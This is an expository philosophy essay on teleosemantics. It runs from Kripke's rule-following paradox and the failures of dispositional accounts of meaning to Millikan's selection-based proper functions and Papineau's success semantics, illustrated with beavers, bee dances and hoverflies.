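# Selection history as a non-circular standard of correct representation

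## Why dispositions alone do not settle what counts as a correct use

A representation, such as a word, sentence, belief or map, stands for something or presents the world as being some way. Representations can be wrong. Someone who points at a cow and says "horse" has made a mistake, but only because of what "horse" means. In a language where "horse" meant cow, she would have been right. A theory of meaning therefore has to explain what makes some uses of a word correct and others incorrect. Philosophers who hope to explain meaning in the terms of the natural sciences, without treating it as a basic ingredient of the world, have found this hard. Teleosemantics, a family of theories whose main defenders include Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, explains what representations mean by their functions, and usually explains functions by a history of selection. A biologist might similarly say that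 hearts are for pumping blood because pumping blood kept earlier hearts in existence. The reason to look to history is that a simpler theory, the dispositional account, fails. It holds that what someone means by a word depends on how she is disposed to use it.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke gave the problem its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he presented the argument as Wittgenstein's, as it had struck him. He did not endorse it himself.

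Take a speaker, Jones, who has learned to add, and suppose that every number she has added so far is smaller than 57. (Some ceiling of this kind exists for everybody, because nobody has done more than a finite number of sums.) She now meets "68 + 57" for the first time and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5. He has no quarrel with her arithmetic. His suggestion is that by "+" she has always meant a different function, quus:

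x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus give the same answer for every sum Jones has done, but for 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. If Jones has always meant quus by "+" and wants to keep using the sign as she did before, she ought to answer 5.

Kripke granted that the suggestion is wild and surely false. But if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false, and the question is which fact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* separates two senses in which "125" might be correct. It is correct arithmetically because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, which the sceptic accepts. It is correct as an answer to the question Jones was asked only if her "+" stands for addition, and the sceptic asks what fact makes it so. He grants her a perfect memory and faultless calculation, so the puzzle is about what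 makes it true that she meant addition, not how she knows it. The same puzzle arises outside arithmetic. "Green" might have meant grue, where a thing is grue if it is green before some future date and blue from then on.

Her past use cannot be the fact the sceptic is asking for, because it is a finite list of cases and infinitely many functions agree with any finite list. More practice would not help, since the sceptic can always define quus to differ from plus only for numbers larger than any she has added.

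Perhaps Jones instructed herself to add x and y by counting out x marbles, counting out y marbles, pushing the heaps together and counting the lot. But the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". Let "quounting" be a procedure that matches counting except that it yields 5 for any heap assembled from a heap of 57 or more. If Jones meant quounting, she was instructing herself to quadd. Any further instruction about how to count would itself need interpreting, and so on without end. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, draws the general lesson that whatever comes before the mind when someone means something, such as a formula, a picture or an imagined sample of green, does not by itself determine how she is to use it, any more than a paint chip on the table does.

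Dispositions look more promising. A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it, because to call it fragile is to say what would happen if something did. Similarly, Jones was disposed to answer "125" to "68 + 57" before anyone asked her. Her dispositions cover more than her past answers, and they rule out quus as the sceptic first defined it.

The sceptic can reply by redefining quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers too large for Jones to add in a lifetime. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, a survey of the debate that Kripke started, was not persuaded that this refutes the dispositional account. Scientists accept laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would be true if such gases existed, and perhaps we can likewise say what Jones would answer if she had a large enough brain and lived long enough. He added that not every idealisation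 is legitimate. A tortoise, for example, is not able to outrun a hare just because a much bigger and faster tortoise could. He later came to think the difficulty about size was serious. But the dispositional account has a worse problem, which arises with small numbers and ordinary animals.

### Dispositions to make mistakes

People lack dispositions for some sums and have mistaken ones for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who regularly forgets to carry. Asked for 19 + 19, he adds the nines, writes down the 8, forgets the 1 and answers 28. Anyone who has taught arithmetic would say that Smith means addition and is bad at it. But if he means whatever function fits his answers, then he means the one that adds each column and discards the carried digit. The value of that function for 19 and 19 is 28, so his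 answer would be correct, even though he was taught addition.

Boghossian makes the same point with the word "horse". Neil applies it to horses, but on a sufficiently dark night he will also apply it to a sufficiently horsey-looking cow. If the word in his mouth means whatever he is disposed to apply it to, then it means *horse or cow*, and he was right about the cow. This gets the meaning of an ordinary word wrong. It also rules out error by definition, since on this account no one could be disposed to apply a word to something it does not apply to.

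Neil's or Smith's disposition to correct himself on a second look does not settle which of his uses are correct, because people are sometimes disposed to correct themselves wrongly. Millikan reports that she does this with long columns of figures.

I find another of Kripke's examples the most telling, but only in the sense that it doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake.

Suppose someone attaches no mathematical function to the sign "\*", and whenever he sees it between two numbers he says whichever number comes to him. If determinism is true, there is a definite answer he would give for every pair, just as there is for "+". Yet none of his answers is right or wrong, so a person can have definite dispositions without having a standard for them to meet.

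Kripke concluded from such cases that the relation between meaning and use is "normative, not descriptive", and philosophers still dispute whether meaning something by a word places anyone under an obligation. The objection from error depends only on the weaker claim that meaningful words have conditions of correct use, which both Millikan and Boghossian accept, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

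### Optimal conditions

The natural repair is to let the meaning of a speaker's word depend only on his dispositions in optimal conditions, the conditions in which his responses would all be correct. Neil calls cows "horse" only in the dark. In daylight, close up and sober, he calls horses "horse" and cows "cow". Calling a cow "horse" on the dark night can then be a mistake, because it departs from what he would say in daylight. Smith's answer of 28 can be a mistake too, if he would answer 38 when rested and in no hurry.

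Boghossian writes the idea as a formula. For any speaker S and any concept R, there must be conditions O such that

O → (S judges that x is R → x is R).

If the conditions are optimal, then whatever the speaker judges to be a horse is a horse. Given such conditions, a theorist could tell what Neil means by "horse" from what he would call a "horse" under them.

Boghossian places two demands on O. The conditions must exclude error, or the theorist will read off the wrong meaning. The theorist must also describe them without semantic or intentional terms (terms for meaning or for what thoughts are about), or the account will be circular. It is easy to meet just one of these demands. "Conditions in which Neil makes no mistakes about horses" excludes error, but it relies on the notion of a mistake, which the account is supposed to explain. "Noon, a clear sky, ten metres" uses no semantic or intentional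 terms, but Neil could still be wrong in those conditions.

### The circularity objection

The objection to optimal conditions runs as follows.

1. On the improved dispositional account, what a speaker means by a word is whatever she would apply it to in optimal conditions.
2. The account assigns the right meaning only if she would make no mistakes in those conditions.
3. The account explains meaning only if someone can specify those conditions without using the notions of meaning or correctness.
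4. No specification that excludes every mistake avoids using those notions.
5. So the account either assigns wrong meanings or presupposes what it was meant to explain.

Nearly all the weight rests on step 4, and philosophers have defended it in two different ways.

Some proposals openly use a semantic word in their specification, like the one about Neil making no mistakes, while others do so implicitly. Kripke considered the suggestion that Jones would give the sum of two enormous numbers if she had the means to carry out her intentions with respect to them. The problem, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that an intention to add already has a definite content, and the sceptic had asked what gives it that content. The conditions "when Neil is not misled" and "when he understands the question" have the same problem.

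The philosopher Jared Warren, whose 2020 proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, describes normal situations without mentioning meaning. He counts a situation as normal when nothing interferes with Jones's general cognitive functioning: she is not drunk or exhausted, and there are no mind-bending chemicals in the air. On his account, she means addition if she is stably disposed to reply with the sum in the great majority of normal situations. The encyclopedia's objection is that a clearheaded Jones who replies with the sum might still mean some quus-like function and be answering wrongly, and that only a clause saying that she means addition could rule this out.

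If that objection is about logical consistency, it proves too much. A description in non-semantic words is always logically consistent with rival claims about meaning, so the objection would defeat every attempt to explain meaning in other terms, good or bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes grant this and restate the challenge as a request for grounds. Why should the dispositions Jones has when clearheaded fix what she means, and not those she has when tired? If the only available answer is that she gets her sums right when clearheaded, then the reason for choosing those conditions depends on the semantic word "right", even if the description of them does not.

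Boghossian's own defence of step 4 is that, with suitable background beliefs, just about any stimulus can produce just about any judgement. Suppose that Neil, sober and in perfect light, is looking at a currawong, an Australian bird that is not a magpie. He may still judge that it is a magpie because he believes that magpies look like that, that magpies are the only birds in the area, or that the Pope is always right and has declared this bird a magpie.

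Optimal conditions for "magpie" must therefore exclude every set of background beliefs that could lead Neil from some other bird, or anything else, to the thought that a magpie is present. The list of such sets is endless, so no one could write it out. A general clause would cover them all by requiring that Neil have no beliefs that would make him take a non-magpie for a magpie. But this clause identifies his beliefs by their content. To restate it in physical or biological terms, a theorist would already need to know what makes a state of Neil's brain a belief about magpies, and would then no longer need the dispositional account.

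This form of the objection is more serious because rewording can remove a stray "correctly" but cannot shorten an endless list. Boghossian concluded that no dispositional account can explain meaning in non-semantic terms. He considered only judgements about things in plain view, where the account is strongest, though he described his case as the beginning of a sketch. His argument depends on how far background beliefs reach, and he claims only that they typically mediate judgement. A representation simpler than a belief, in a creature without such background beliefs, might therefore escape it. In a two-part paper by Weir and Miller, Weir tries to restore the credibility of the dispositional approach.

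### A test for circularity

Both forms of the objection raise the question of whether a theorist who favours some conditions over others can pick out the favoured conditions without mentioning meaning, truth or correctness.

Picking out the dispositions that determine correct use requires both describing them and giving a reason for favouring them, since Warren's proposal runs into trouble over the reason, not the description. Identifying a belief by its content counts as mentioning meaning. A theorist may use a word that seems to presuppose meaning if it can be replaced with a definition that does not.

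"Conditions in which Neil classifies horses correctly" is circular, because it already assumes a standard of correctness. "Daylight, ten metres, sober" is not circular, but it gives no reason for choosing those conditions and does not cover Neil's beliefs about birds. "Conditions in which Neil's eyes and brain are working as they are supposed to" is harder to assess. The phrase "supposed to" sets a standard without mentioning meaning, but the description is still circular unless we can say what eyes and brains are supposed to do without saying that they are supposed to produce true beliefs.

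Boghossian allowed that if someone could establish, without begging the question, that a certain state of a speaker's cognitive mechanisms is one of proper functioning, the result might be a non-circular account of how she would ideally respond. He then argued that no one would find a set of error-free conditions, in evolutionary biology or anywhere else. He named Papineau's theory as one of those he had in mind, but declined to say whether Millikan's, in which purposes that come from a history of selection supply the standard, was a theory of this kind.

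## Selected functions, Normal conditions and correctness in Millikan's account

Millikan starts from the fact that purposes can go unfulfilled. Someone who sets out to post a letter and forgets has failed by the standard of her own purpose. A disposition cannot fail in this way, because a glass that does not break in the circumstances in which it was supposedly disposed to break did not have that disposition. Millikan proposes that to mean addition by "+" is to have the purpose of following the rule for addition, and that an answer is wrong when it fails that purpose.

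Jones cannot have this purpose simply by describing it to herself, because the description would need interpreting, just as her instructions about counting marbles did. Millikan concludes that people's most basic purposes must be ones they do not represent. Her model is the purpose of a bodily organ. A heart is for pumping blood, although hearts have no thoughts and, if the theory of evolution is right, nobody designed them. She explains such purposes by their history, and then uses them to explain what makes a representation correct.

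### Proper functions

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, calls such a purpose a proper function. She gives a rough version of a definition that fills two chapters of her first book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). For an item A to have F as a proper function, it is necessary, and close to sufficient, that A meets one of these conditions:

1. A is a copy of earlier items, or a copy of a copy. Those items did F, partly because they had the properties that A has copied from them, and A exists because they did F.
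2. A is the product of a mechanism that has F as a proper function and that, in its circumstances, normally brings F about by producing something like A.

Condition 2 covers derived proper functions, which Millikan needs for learned behaviour and learned concepts. Condition 1 is the basic case, and the heart satisfies it. People's hearts descend, through genes, from earlier hearts. Those hearts pumped blood because of their muscle and valves, which later hearts have inherited, and the pumping kept their owners alive long enough to have children. The earlier hearts also made a sound, but the sound kept nobody alive, so it does not help explain why there are hearts today. Pumping is therefore a proper function of the heart, unlike making a sound.

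The copying requirement connects an item to its predecessors, so that what they did can help explain why it exists. Resemblance is not enough. A piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar, but it is not for rowing, and the scratches a glacier leaves on a rock may look like the word "green", but they are not a word.

An item also doesn't have a selected function just because its ancestors had effects that led to more items of the same type. In the water cycle, clouds produce rain, the rain fills lakes, and water evaporating from the lakes forms new clouds. Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, notes that every stage of a cyclical process would pass such a weak test. She therefore adds that the lineage must have survived because of a correlation between a trait and its effect. A correlation requires negative cases as well as positive ones, which in practice means competitors that lacked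 the trait and did worse. Hearts had such competitors, since animals whose hearts pumped badly left fewer descendants, but clouds had none.

Items can have a function defined this way even if most of them never perform it. Very few sperm reach an ovum, but reaching one is still a proper function of sperm, because only those that did passed on the genes for making more sperm with tails. An item may also be incapable of performing its function. A diseased heart that cannot pump is still for pumping, and a deaf ear is still for hearing, because each descends from organs that did these things. Millikan regards such defective items as the main reason for looking to history. Any theory can explain why a working heart counts as a pump, but without history it is harder to explain why a heart that has never pumped belongs in the same category, except by appealing to a vague resemblance.

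The historical definition leaves open how far back to look. Natural selection favoured the wings of the emu's distant ancestors for flight, but it would be odd to say that an emu's small wings are failing to do what they are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a common solution from the philosophers Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith, which is to make functions depend on recent selection. Selection can continue long after a trait has become universal, because it keeps removing harmful new mutations.

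Philosophers who agree that functions come from selection disagree about whether a structure must be copied to get a function directly. Some processes, such as the selection of connections between brain cells, preserve certain structures and eliminate others without copying any of them. Justin Garson and Papineau hold that surviving such a process can give a structure a function directly. Roloff replies to this challenge in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Millikan can already assign the structure a derived function, from the mechanism that produced it. Garson grants that this would work but finds it inelegant. The structure gets a function either way, so the disagreement matters less to a theory of meaning than it may seem.

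People can know what a heart is for without knowing its selection history. William Harvey discovered that hearts circulate blood more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, and several philosophers have cited him against historical definitions of function. Millikan replies that she is defining what functions are, not analysing what people have in mind when they use the word "function". Her definition is meant to be like the chemist's definition of water as H2O, which doesn't tell us how people recognised water before chemistry.

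### Functions as present causal roles

The main alternative comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins, who in 1975 defined a part's function as its contribution to whichever capacity of a larger system an investigator wants to explain. On this definition, hearts have the function of pumping because pumping contributes to the body's capacity to distribute oxygen, regardless of the hearts' history.

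Cummins also denied that a trait's effects explain why an animal has it. He argued that the animal's genes explain this, and that the genes arose by mutation. Millikan answers that an event can have more than one cause. If selection favoured a trait for some effect, at least some of the animal's ancestors must have survived or reproduced because of that effect. The effect is therefore a cause of the animal's existence, along with its genes.

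Millikan accepts Cummins's definition as an account of how biologists explain the workings of a system. But it assigns functions where there are no purposes. By this definition, clouds have the function of producing rain in the water cycle, yet a cloud that drifts away without raining has not malfunctioned. The functions it assigns also depend on choices that the system does not settle. A washing machine can clean clothes and rattle the dishes in the cupboard. It might even clean clothes with its motor off if the floor shook in the right way. Whether each of these counts as the machine working depends on which inputs and surroundings the investigator allows. The dispositional account of meaning had the same trouble choosing between conditions.

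Some philosophers who base functions on present causal roles have tried to add a standard by counting statistically unusual behavior as abnormal. But this would make a sperm that reaches an ovum abnormal, since very few do. Others reply that biology has no need of a notion of malfunction. They may be right about biology, and *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, an essay by Mohan Matthen, notes that the historical reading of functions remains contested. But Millikan's theory of representation does not depend on how biologists use the word "function" or whether they need a notion of malfunction. It needs a standard that an item can fail to meet, and selection history provides one.

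### Normal explanations and Normal conditions

In her 1984 book, Millikan defines a Normal explanation, with a capital N, as "a preponderant explanation for those historical cases where a proper function was performed". Artiga illustrates the definition with the heart in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. An explanation of how hearts have circulated blood has to include a supply of oxygen, a closed circuit of vessels and regular electrical impulses, which are Normal conditions for the heart. A longer explanation would include the source of the impulses, and a complete one would include the strength of gravity. Millikan's theory of representation relies on the shortest explanation that still shows how the function was performed.

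The word "preponderant" excludes freak successes. Suppose a patient's heart stops and a machine circulates her blood until surgeons can restart her heart. Her blood circulates, but not in the way that explains why hearts exist.

Philosophers often describe what an animal is disposed to do "in normal conditions" without saying which conditions they mean. Millikan points out that they cannot mean the conditions in which the animal operates properly, since they are trying to explain proper operation. She considers several other readings, using the example of Amos, a mouse disposed to run away from cats. Amos will not run away under water, at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit, or just after swallowing cyanide.

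Average conditions are a poor way to define normal conditions, because the universe is on average almost empty and close to absolute zero. If we average only over places where mice live, Amos's dispositions will depend on what happens to other mice. If every mouse except Amos were sent into space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, and Amos's main disposition in normal conditions would be to explode.

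Defining Normal conditions as those in which a mouse would do best would not help us explain what running away is for. The best world for Amos the mouse would contain no cats, and a drug in his water would stop his cells from ageing. If he had diabetes, someone would give him insulin.

On Millikan's view, the Normal conditions for a mouse's running away are those in which running away actually helped mice survive. These included air to breathe, ground to run on, and cats. Being under water is Normal for a shark but not for a mouse, because they have different histories.

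An item's health is also distinct from its Normal conditions. A healthy sperm with no ovum in reach lacks one of its Normal conditions. A diseased heart may fail to pump even when its Normal conditions, such as plenty of oxygen and undamaged vessels, are present. Millikan's account of error depends on distinguishing failures caused by the item from failures caused by its circumstances.

### Producers, consumers and the correctness condition

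Hearts and sperm have functions, but they are not true or false of anything. To explain representation, Millikan next places a representation between two mechanisms that evolved, or learned, to work together. The producer makes the representation and the consumer uses it.

In Millikan's standard example, a beaver that notices danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers that hear the slap dive for cover. The producer is the mechanism in the first beaver that causes the slap, and the consumers are the mechanisms in the other beavers that respond to it. A producer and its consumer can also belong to the same animal. A frog's visual system produces a signal when something small and dark moves nearby, and the mechanism that shoots out the frog's tongue consumes the signal.

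The consumer determines the correctness condition in the following way:

1. Find what the consumer is for, which is whatever earlier consumers did that helped to keep consumers of that type in existence.
2. Give the Normal explanation of how they did it in response to representations of this type.
3. Among the Normal conditions in that explanation, find the one to which the representation had to correspond. This is its correctness condition.

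For the beavers, the consumer's function is to get the animal away from danger. Diving did this when danger was near and otherwise wasted time and energy. The presence of danger is therefore part of the explanation of how diving helped, so the slap represents danger. If a beaver slaps when there is no danger, the slap misrepresents.

Millikan determines what a beaver's slap represents by looking for the circumstance that past successes depended on, not for what would make a beaver slap in optimal conditions. Beavers may therefore have given false alarms for most of their history. The slap still represents danger if there was danger often enough for the habit of diving to benefit them overall.

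The explanation of how the beavers escaped also includes oxygen, since they could not have swum to safety without it. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, explain why the slap does not represent oxygen as well. Millikan holds that representations always belong to a system, in which a change to the representation corresponds to a change in what it represents. She calls this correspondence a mapping rule. For the beavers it is:

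slap at place *p* and time *t* → danger at place *p* and time *t*

When the place or time of the slap changes, so does the place or time of the danger it represents. The oxygen supply is much the same whether or not a beaver slaps, and it is not part of the correspondence that helped beavers survive. Other philosophers get the same result by requiring that the condition be specific to the representation. Danger meets this requirement because it is a Normal condition only when there is a slap, while oxygen is needed all the time.

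### The angle of a bee's dance

A honeybee's dance has a richer mapping rule. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances in a figure of eight, waggling as it runs along the middle. Other bees watch, then fly off to look for the nectar. The angle of the run depends on the nectar's direction relative to the sun, and its length depends on the distance to the nectar. In a review of one of Millikan's later books, Shea gives the example of a vertical dance with three waggles, which sends the other bees about 150 metres towards the sun.

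If we suppose that each waggle stands for 50 metres, and measure angles clockwise, the mapping rule is:

direction of nectar = direction of the sun + angle of the dance from the vertical
distance of nectar = 50 metres × number of waggles

At midday in Europe the sun is due south, at a compass bearing of 180°. A dance at 40° clockwise from the vertical with four waggles is then correct if there is nectar 200 metres from the hive at a bearing of 220°, roughly south-west. If the nectar is at 240° instead, bees that follow the dance exactly will arrive about 70 metres from it.

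This rule sets the standard because it explains how earlier bees found food. The consumer is the mechanism in each watching bee that turns the pattern of the dance into a direction of flight, and one of its functions is to get the bee to nectar. In earlier bees, this mechanism succeeded in the Normal way when dances corresponded to the position of nectar according to the rule. A dance at exactly 40° with four waggles has a derived proper function even if no bee has performed it before, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching dances to the position of the nectar.

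The dance can be incorrect in several ways. The dancer may have an injury that makes it run at the wrong angle. Or the dancer may be healthy and dance at the right angle for the flowers it visited, but a cow has since eaten them. In both cases there is no nectar where the dance represents it as being, so the dance misrepresents, but only in the first has any part of the bee malfunctioned.

Dances also have a second kind of content. One function of the dance is to get other bees to fly 200 metres at 220°, so Millikan holds that it directs them to go there as well as describing where the nectar is. She calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. She thinks that in people, separate representations usually do these two jobs, with beliefs describing the world and desires directing action. Artiga argues that her definitions do not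 allow this separation, and that if any representations have both kinds of content, they all do. The objection threatens her distinction between beliefs and desires, but not her account of when a description is correct.

### How much the consumer should decide

Because the correctness condition depends on what the consumer needs, it can have little to do with what the producer detects. Paul Pietroski objected to this in 1992 with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that occurs when they see red and that they enjoy. Every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the red sunrise. Their predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn, so these kimu survive and the mutation spreads. By Millikan's rule, the brain state represents the absence of snorf, because climbing the hill helped the kimu only by taking them away from snorf. Pietroski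 thinks the state obviously represents red.

According to Ryder and colleagues, Millikan replies that many representations, such as beliefs about the future, concern things their producers have not detected. She also thinks the story seems absurd because it attributes to the whole animal a content that belongs only to a mechanism inside it. This second reply makes the result easier to accept, since a mechanism in the kimu might represent safety while the kimu itself wants only to look at something red. But it also means that we cannot work out from the rule alone what a whole animal thinks or wants.

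A different worry is that the rule makes contents too specific. A frog gained nothing from catching a fly that gave it a fatal disease, or from catching one while a hungry crow stood beside it, so the frog's signal might represent uninfected food with no crow nearby. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan answers that the signal could have this content only if the frog's visual system had the function of producing signals that corresponded to all of these conditions. The system could have that function only if it were sensitive to evidence of infections and crows, which it isn't. This answer gives the producer more influence over content than many passages in Millikan's early writings suggest, although she rejects the reading that the consumer alone determines content.

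Some defenders of teleosemantics, including Karen Neander, give the producer the leading role, at least in perception. On their view, a sensory representation has the function of carrying information about what caused it. Millikan objects that a representation can be true by luck. Suppose someone concludes from misleading evidence that Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and he happens to be there. Her belief carries no information about where he is, because she would have formed it even if he had been elsewhere. But it is true, and if she goes next door to speak to him, she will succeed. A true belief serves its consumer equally well however it arose. Millikan infers that selection favoured producers for making true representations, not for making them in one particular way. The example is a strong reason to distinguish whether a representation is correct from whether its producer worked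 properly.

### The hoverfly's two rules

Male hoverflies of many species spend much of the day hovering in one spot, ready to dart after any female that passes. Millikan uses a 1978 study of these chases by the biologists Thomas Collett and Michael Land to show how a creature can follow a rule without representing it. The male turns away from the female and accelerates in a straight line to a point where their paths will meet, rather than steering towards her and tracking her. A simple rule is enough because females vary so little. They are all about the same size, so he first sees them at about the same distance, 0.7 metres. They cruise at about 8 metres per second, and he accelerates at 30 to 35 metres per second squared.

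The rule is:

turn = image angle − (angular velocity ÷ 10) ± 180°

The image angle is how far the female's image lies from the centre of the male's view, in degrees. The angular velocity is how fast the image is moving, in degrees per second. Both have a sign to show their direction. For an image at 60° that is moving at 100° per second, the calculation is 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so he should turn 130° in the negative direction. (Adding 180 instead of subtracting it gives 230°, which leaves him facing the same way.)

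He turns away from her because he can meet her only by setting off in roughly the direction she is going. At 0.7 metres, an image moving at 100° per second comes from something crossing his line of sight at only about 1.2 metres per second. Since a female flies at 8 metres per second, she must be coming almost straight at him. He needs about a quarter of a second to reach her speed, and by then she will have flown two metres and passed him.

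Millikan calls this the proximal hoverfly rule because it concerns the image on the fly's retina, not the object that caused it. She thinks it very unlikely that the fly consults a formula. A male has the purpose of following the rule because he inherited a mechanism that spread partly by making earlier males conform to it. A blind male has this purpose too, although he has no disposition to follow the rule. Normal males are disposed to be squashed when stepped on, but that disposition never helped any hoverfly reproduce, so it is not among their purposes. Millikan argues that history also excludes artificial variants of the rule, such as a "quoverfly" rule modelled on quus.

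If a gust of wind spins a male hoverfly to the correct angle, his movement conforms to the rule, but he has not followed it. In Millikan's sense, he follows the rule only if his conformity has a Normal explanation, and the Normal explanation of his turns involves his eyes, nerves and muscles. She calls the ability to conform to a rule in the Normal way a competence, to distinguish it from a mere disposition to behave as the rule requires.

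The proximal rule is a means of following another rule, "If you see a female, catch it", which Millikan calls the distal hoverfly rule. A healthy male almost always follows the proximal rule, since that depends mostly on his own body. He is much worse at following the distal rule, because catching a female also depends on the wind, her size and speed, and perhaps whether she is willing. Following the distal rule is still one of his purposes, just as reaching an ovum is the purpose of sperm even though most of them fail.

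Suppose someone tosses a pebble past a hovering male. Its image is the right size for a female at the distance where he usually sees them, and it moves at a plausible speed. He makes exactly the turn that the proximal rule requires and darts after the pebble. His eyes, nerves and muscles have worked as they did in his ancestors, but he has still made a mistake, because he is chasing something that is not a female. His visual system is the producer of a signal, and his chasing mechanism is the consumer, which uses the signal to intercept females. That mechanism has succeeded in the Normal way only when there was a female to intercept, so the signal is correct only if a female is passing, and the pebble does not satisfy that condition.

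The verdict that a male hoverfly errs in chasing a pebble depends on what the chase is for. Collett and Land found that males chase distant birds and midges as well as pebbles, so one might say that a male's real purpose is to chase anything whose image is about half a degree across, in which case chasing the pebble is no mistake. Millikan calls this way of choosing targets the "overkill rule" and denies that following it is one of the male's purposes, because only the chases that ended with females produced more hoverflies.

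## Papineau's account of truth as the condition for successful action

A beaver's tail slap makes other beavers dive, whatever else they are doing. Human beliefs rarely have such a fixed result. Someone who believes it is about to rain may take an umbrella, bring in the washing or run outside to get wet, depending on what she wants. David Papineau built his version of teleosemantics around this fact. He asks how beliefs and desires together produce action, and explains the truth of a belief by the success of the actions it leads to.

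Papineau (1984), in *Representation and Explanation*, proposed the idea to fill a gap in functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causes and effects inside a person. A desire for ice cream and a belief about the fridge together move someone's legs towards the kitchen. But they would do so in the same way whatever they were about, so functionalism seems to leave out what they represent.

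Adding causes from outside the head does not settle what a belief is about, as Papineau explains in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993). If a belief were about whatever causes it, a belief about ice cream would also be about the plastic ice creams that fool people. The same problem made Neil's "horse" seem to mean *horse or cow*. Nor can a desire be for whatever it causes, because acting on a desire has many results that nobody wanted.

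### What desires and beliefs are for

Papineau uses selection history to identify which of a desire's results is its satisfaction condition. It is the result that selection favoured the desire for producing. A desire counts as a desire for water because desires of that type got water into the body, and this is why people kept forming them. The selection need not be genetic. It can also happen through learning within one animal's life, as when a pigeon keeps pressing a bar because pressing has brought it food.

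Beliefs need different treatment. A function is always an effect, and a belief has no effect of its own to be selected for. Its function is to help bring about whatever the accompanying desires are for. Papineau therefore defines truth for beliefs by way of satisfaction for desires:

*The truth condition of a belief is the condition which guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them.*

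This definition does not depend on what usually causes the belief. In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau gives the example of a forgetful person who goes to the fridge when she wants ice cream. She believes that there is ice cream in the fridge now, even if ice cream that was there last week generally causes such beliefs in her. She will get ice cream only if there is some there today.

In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) restates the structure using Millikan's notion of a consumer. A consumer has the function of achieving an end E, and it responds to a representation R with behaviour B. R represents C, the condition that ensures B brings about E.

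In *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, Kingsbury tests theories of this type with the example of Anna, who believes that it is going to rain, wants to stay dry and takes an umbrella.

1. The end E is staying dry. Suppose that desires of this type persisted because they led people to keep dry.
2. The representation R is her belief, and together with the desire it produces the behaviour B, taking the umbrella.
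3. The condition C is whatever guarantees that acting on this belief gets her what she wants.

The obvious candidate for C is rain, but one outing is not enough to establish this, because Anna would also stay dry under a clear sky. The definition, however, covers every action based on beliefs of the same type. When Anna wants her tomatoes watered, the same belief leads her to leave the watering can in the shed. This works if it rains, but without rain it fails unless a neighbour waters the tomatoes with a hose. Even then, he would not fill the barrel under her gutter, for which she is also relying on rain. Rain is the condition that guarantees success in all these cases, so it is the truth condition of her belief.

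### Success semantics and the threatened circle

The idea that truth makes action succeed is older than teleosemantics. Papineau traces it to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, writing in 1927, and theories that develop it are known as success semantics. It is appealing because it gives truth a role in explanation. If a fisherman believes that there are lobsters in a bay, that belief helps explain why he sets his traps there, even if it is false. To explain why he catches lobsters, we must add that the belief is true.

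Success semantics by itself needs no selection history. But it explains the truth of beliefs in terms of the satisfaction of desires, and desires are representations too. A theory of all representation must therefore also explain what determines a desire's satisfaction condition. It could define that condition as the result guaranteed to follow from acting on the desire when the beliefs behind the action are true, but this would be circular, because satisfaction was supposed to explain truth.

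Papineau compares this to trying to solve a single equation with two unknowns. Both definitions express one principle:

*Actions based on true beliefs satisfy the desires they are aimed at.*

The principle restricts how we may interpret someone's beliefs and desires together, but it allows too many interpretations. Suppose Anna drinks from a mug because she wants coffee and believes that there is coffee in it. We could reinterpret her by swapping coffee and tea in the contents of all her beliefs and desires. On this reading, she wants tea and believes that the mug contains tea. If that belief is true, drinking from the mug will satisfy her desire. The principle holds on both readings, so we cannot use it to decide which is right.

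Selection history determines what a desire is for. If Anna's desire belongs to a type that persisted because it led her to drink coffee, then it is a desire for coffee, and her belief is true if there is coffee in the mug. We can describe that history without mentioning truth or satisfaction, because it includes only the fact that states of a certain type, acting together with other states, caused her to drink coffee and persisted because of that effect.

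Desires and beliefs still depend on each other in practice, as Papineau accepts. Someone who wants coffee will not get any without beliefs about where to find it. But the heart and lungs also depend on each other. The lungs cannot oxygenate the blood unless the heart circulates it, and circulating the blood does little good unless the lungs oxygenate it, yet biologists do not have to define either organ's function in terms of the other's.

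The definition still relies on the notion of truth in another place. Anna's belief about rain does not guarantee that her action will succeed if she is wrong about which object in the hall is her umbrella, so the definition has to assume that her other beliefs are true. Papineau responds by applying the definition to all her beliefs at once, like a set of simultaneous equations, and looking for the assignment of truth conditions that satisfies the whole set, though he does not prove that there is exactly one.

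Anna might also reason badly from true beliefs, so her actions must follow validly from them. Validity is normally defined as the preservation of truth, so Papineau appeals to selection history again. The selected function of the mechanism that draws conclusions is to produce new beliefs whose conditions are sure to obtain if the conditions of the old ones do. A theorist can describe the functions of desires, beliefs and inference this way without using the words "true" and "valid", and then define both words by those functions.

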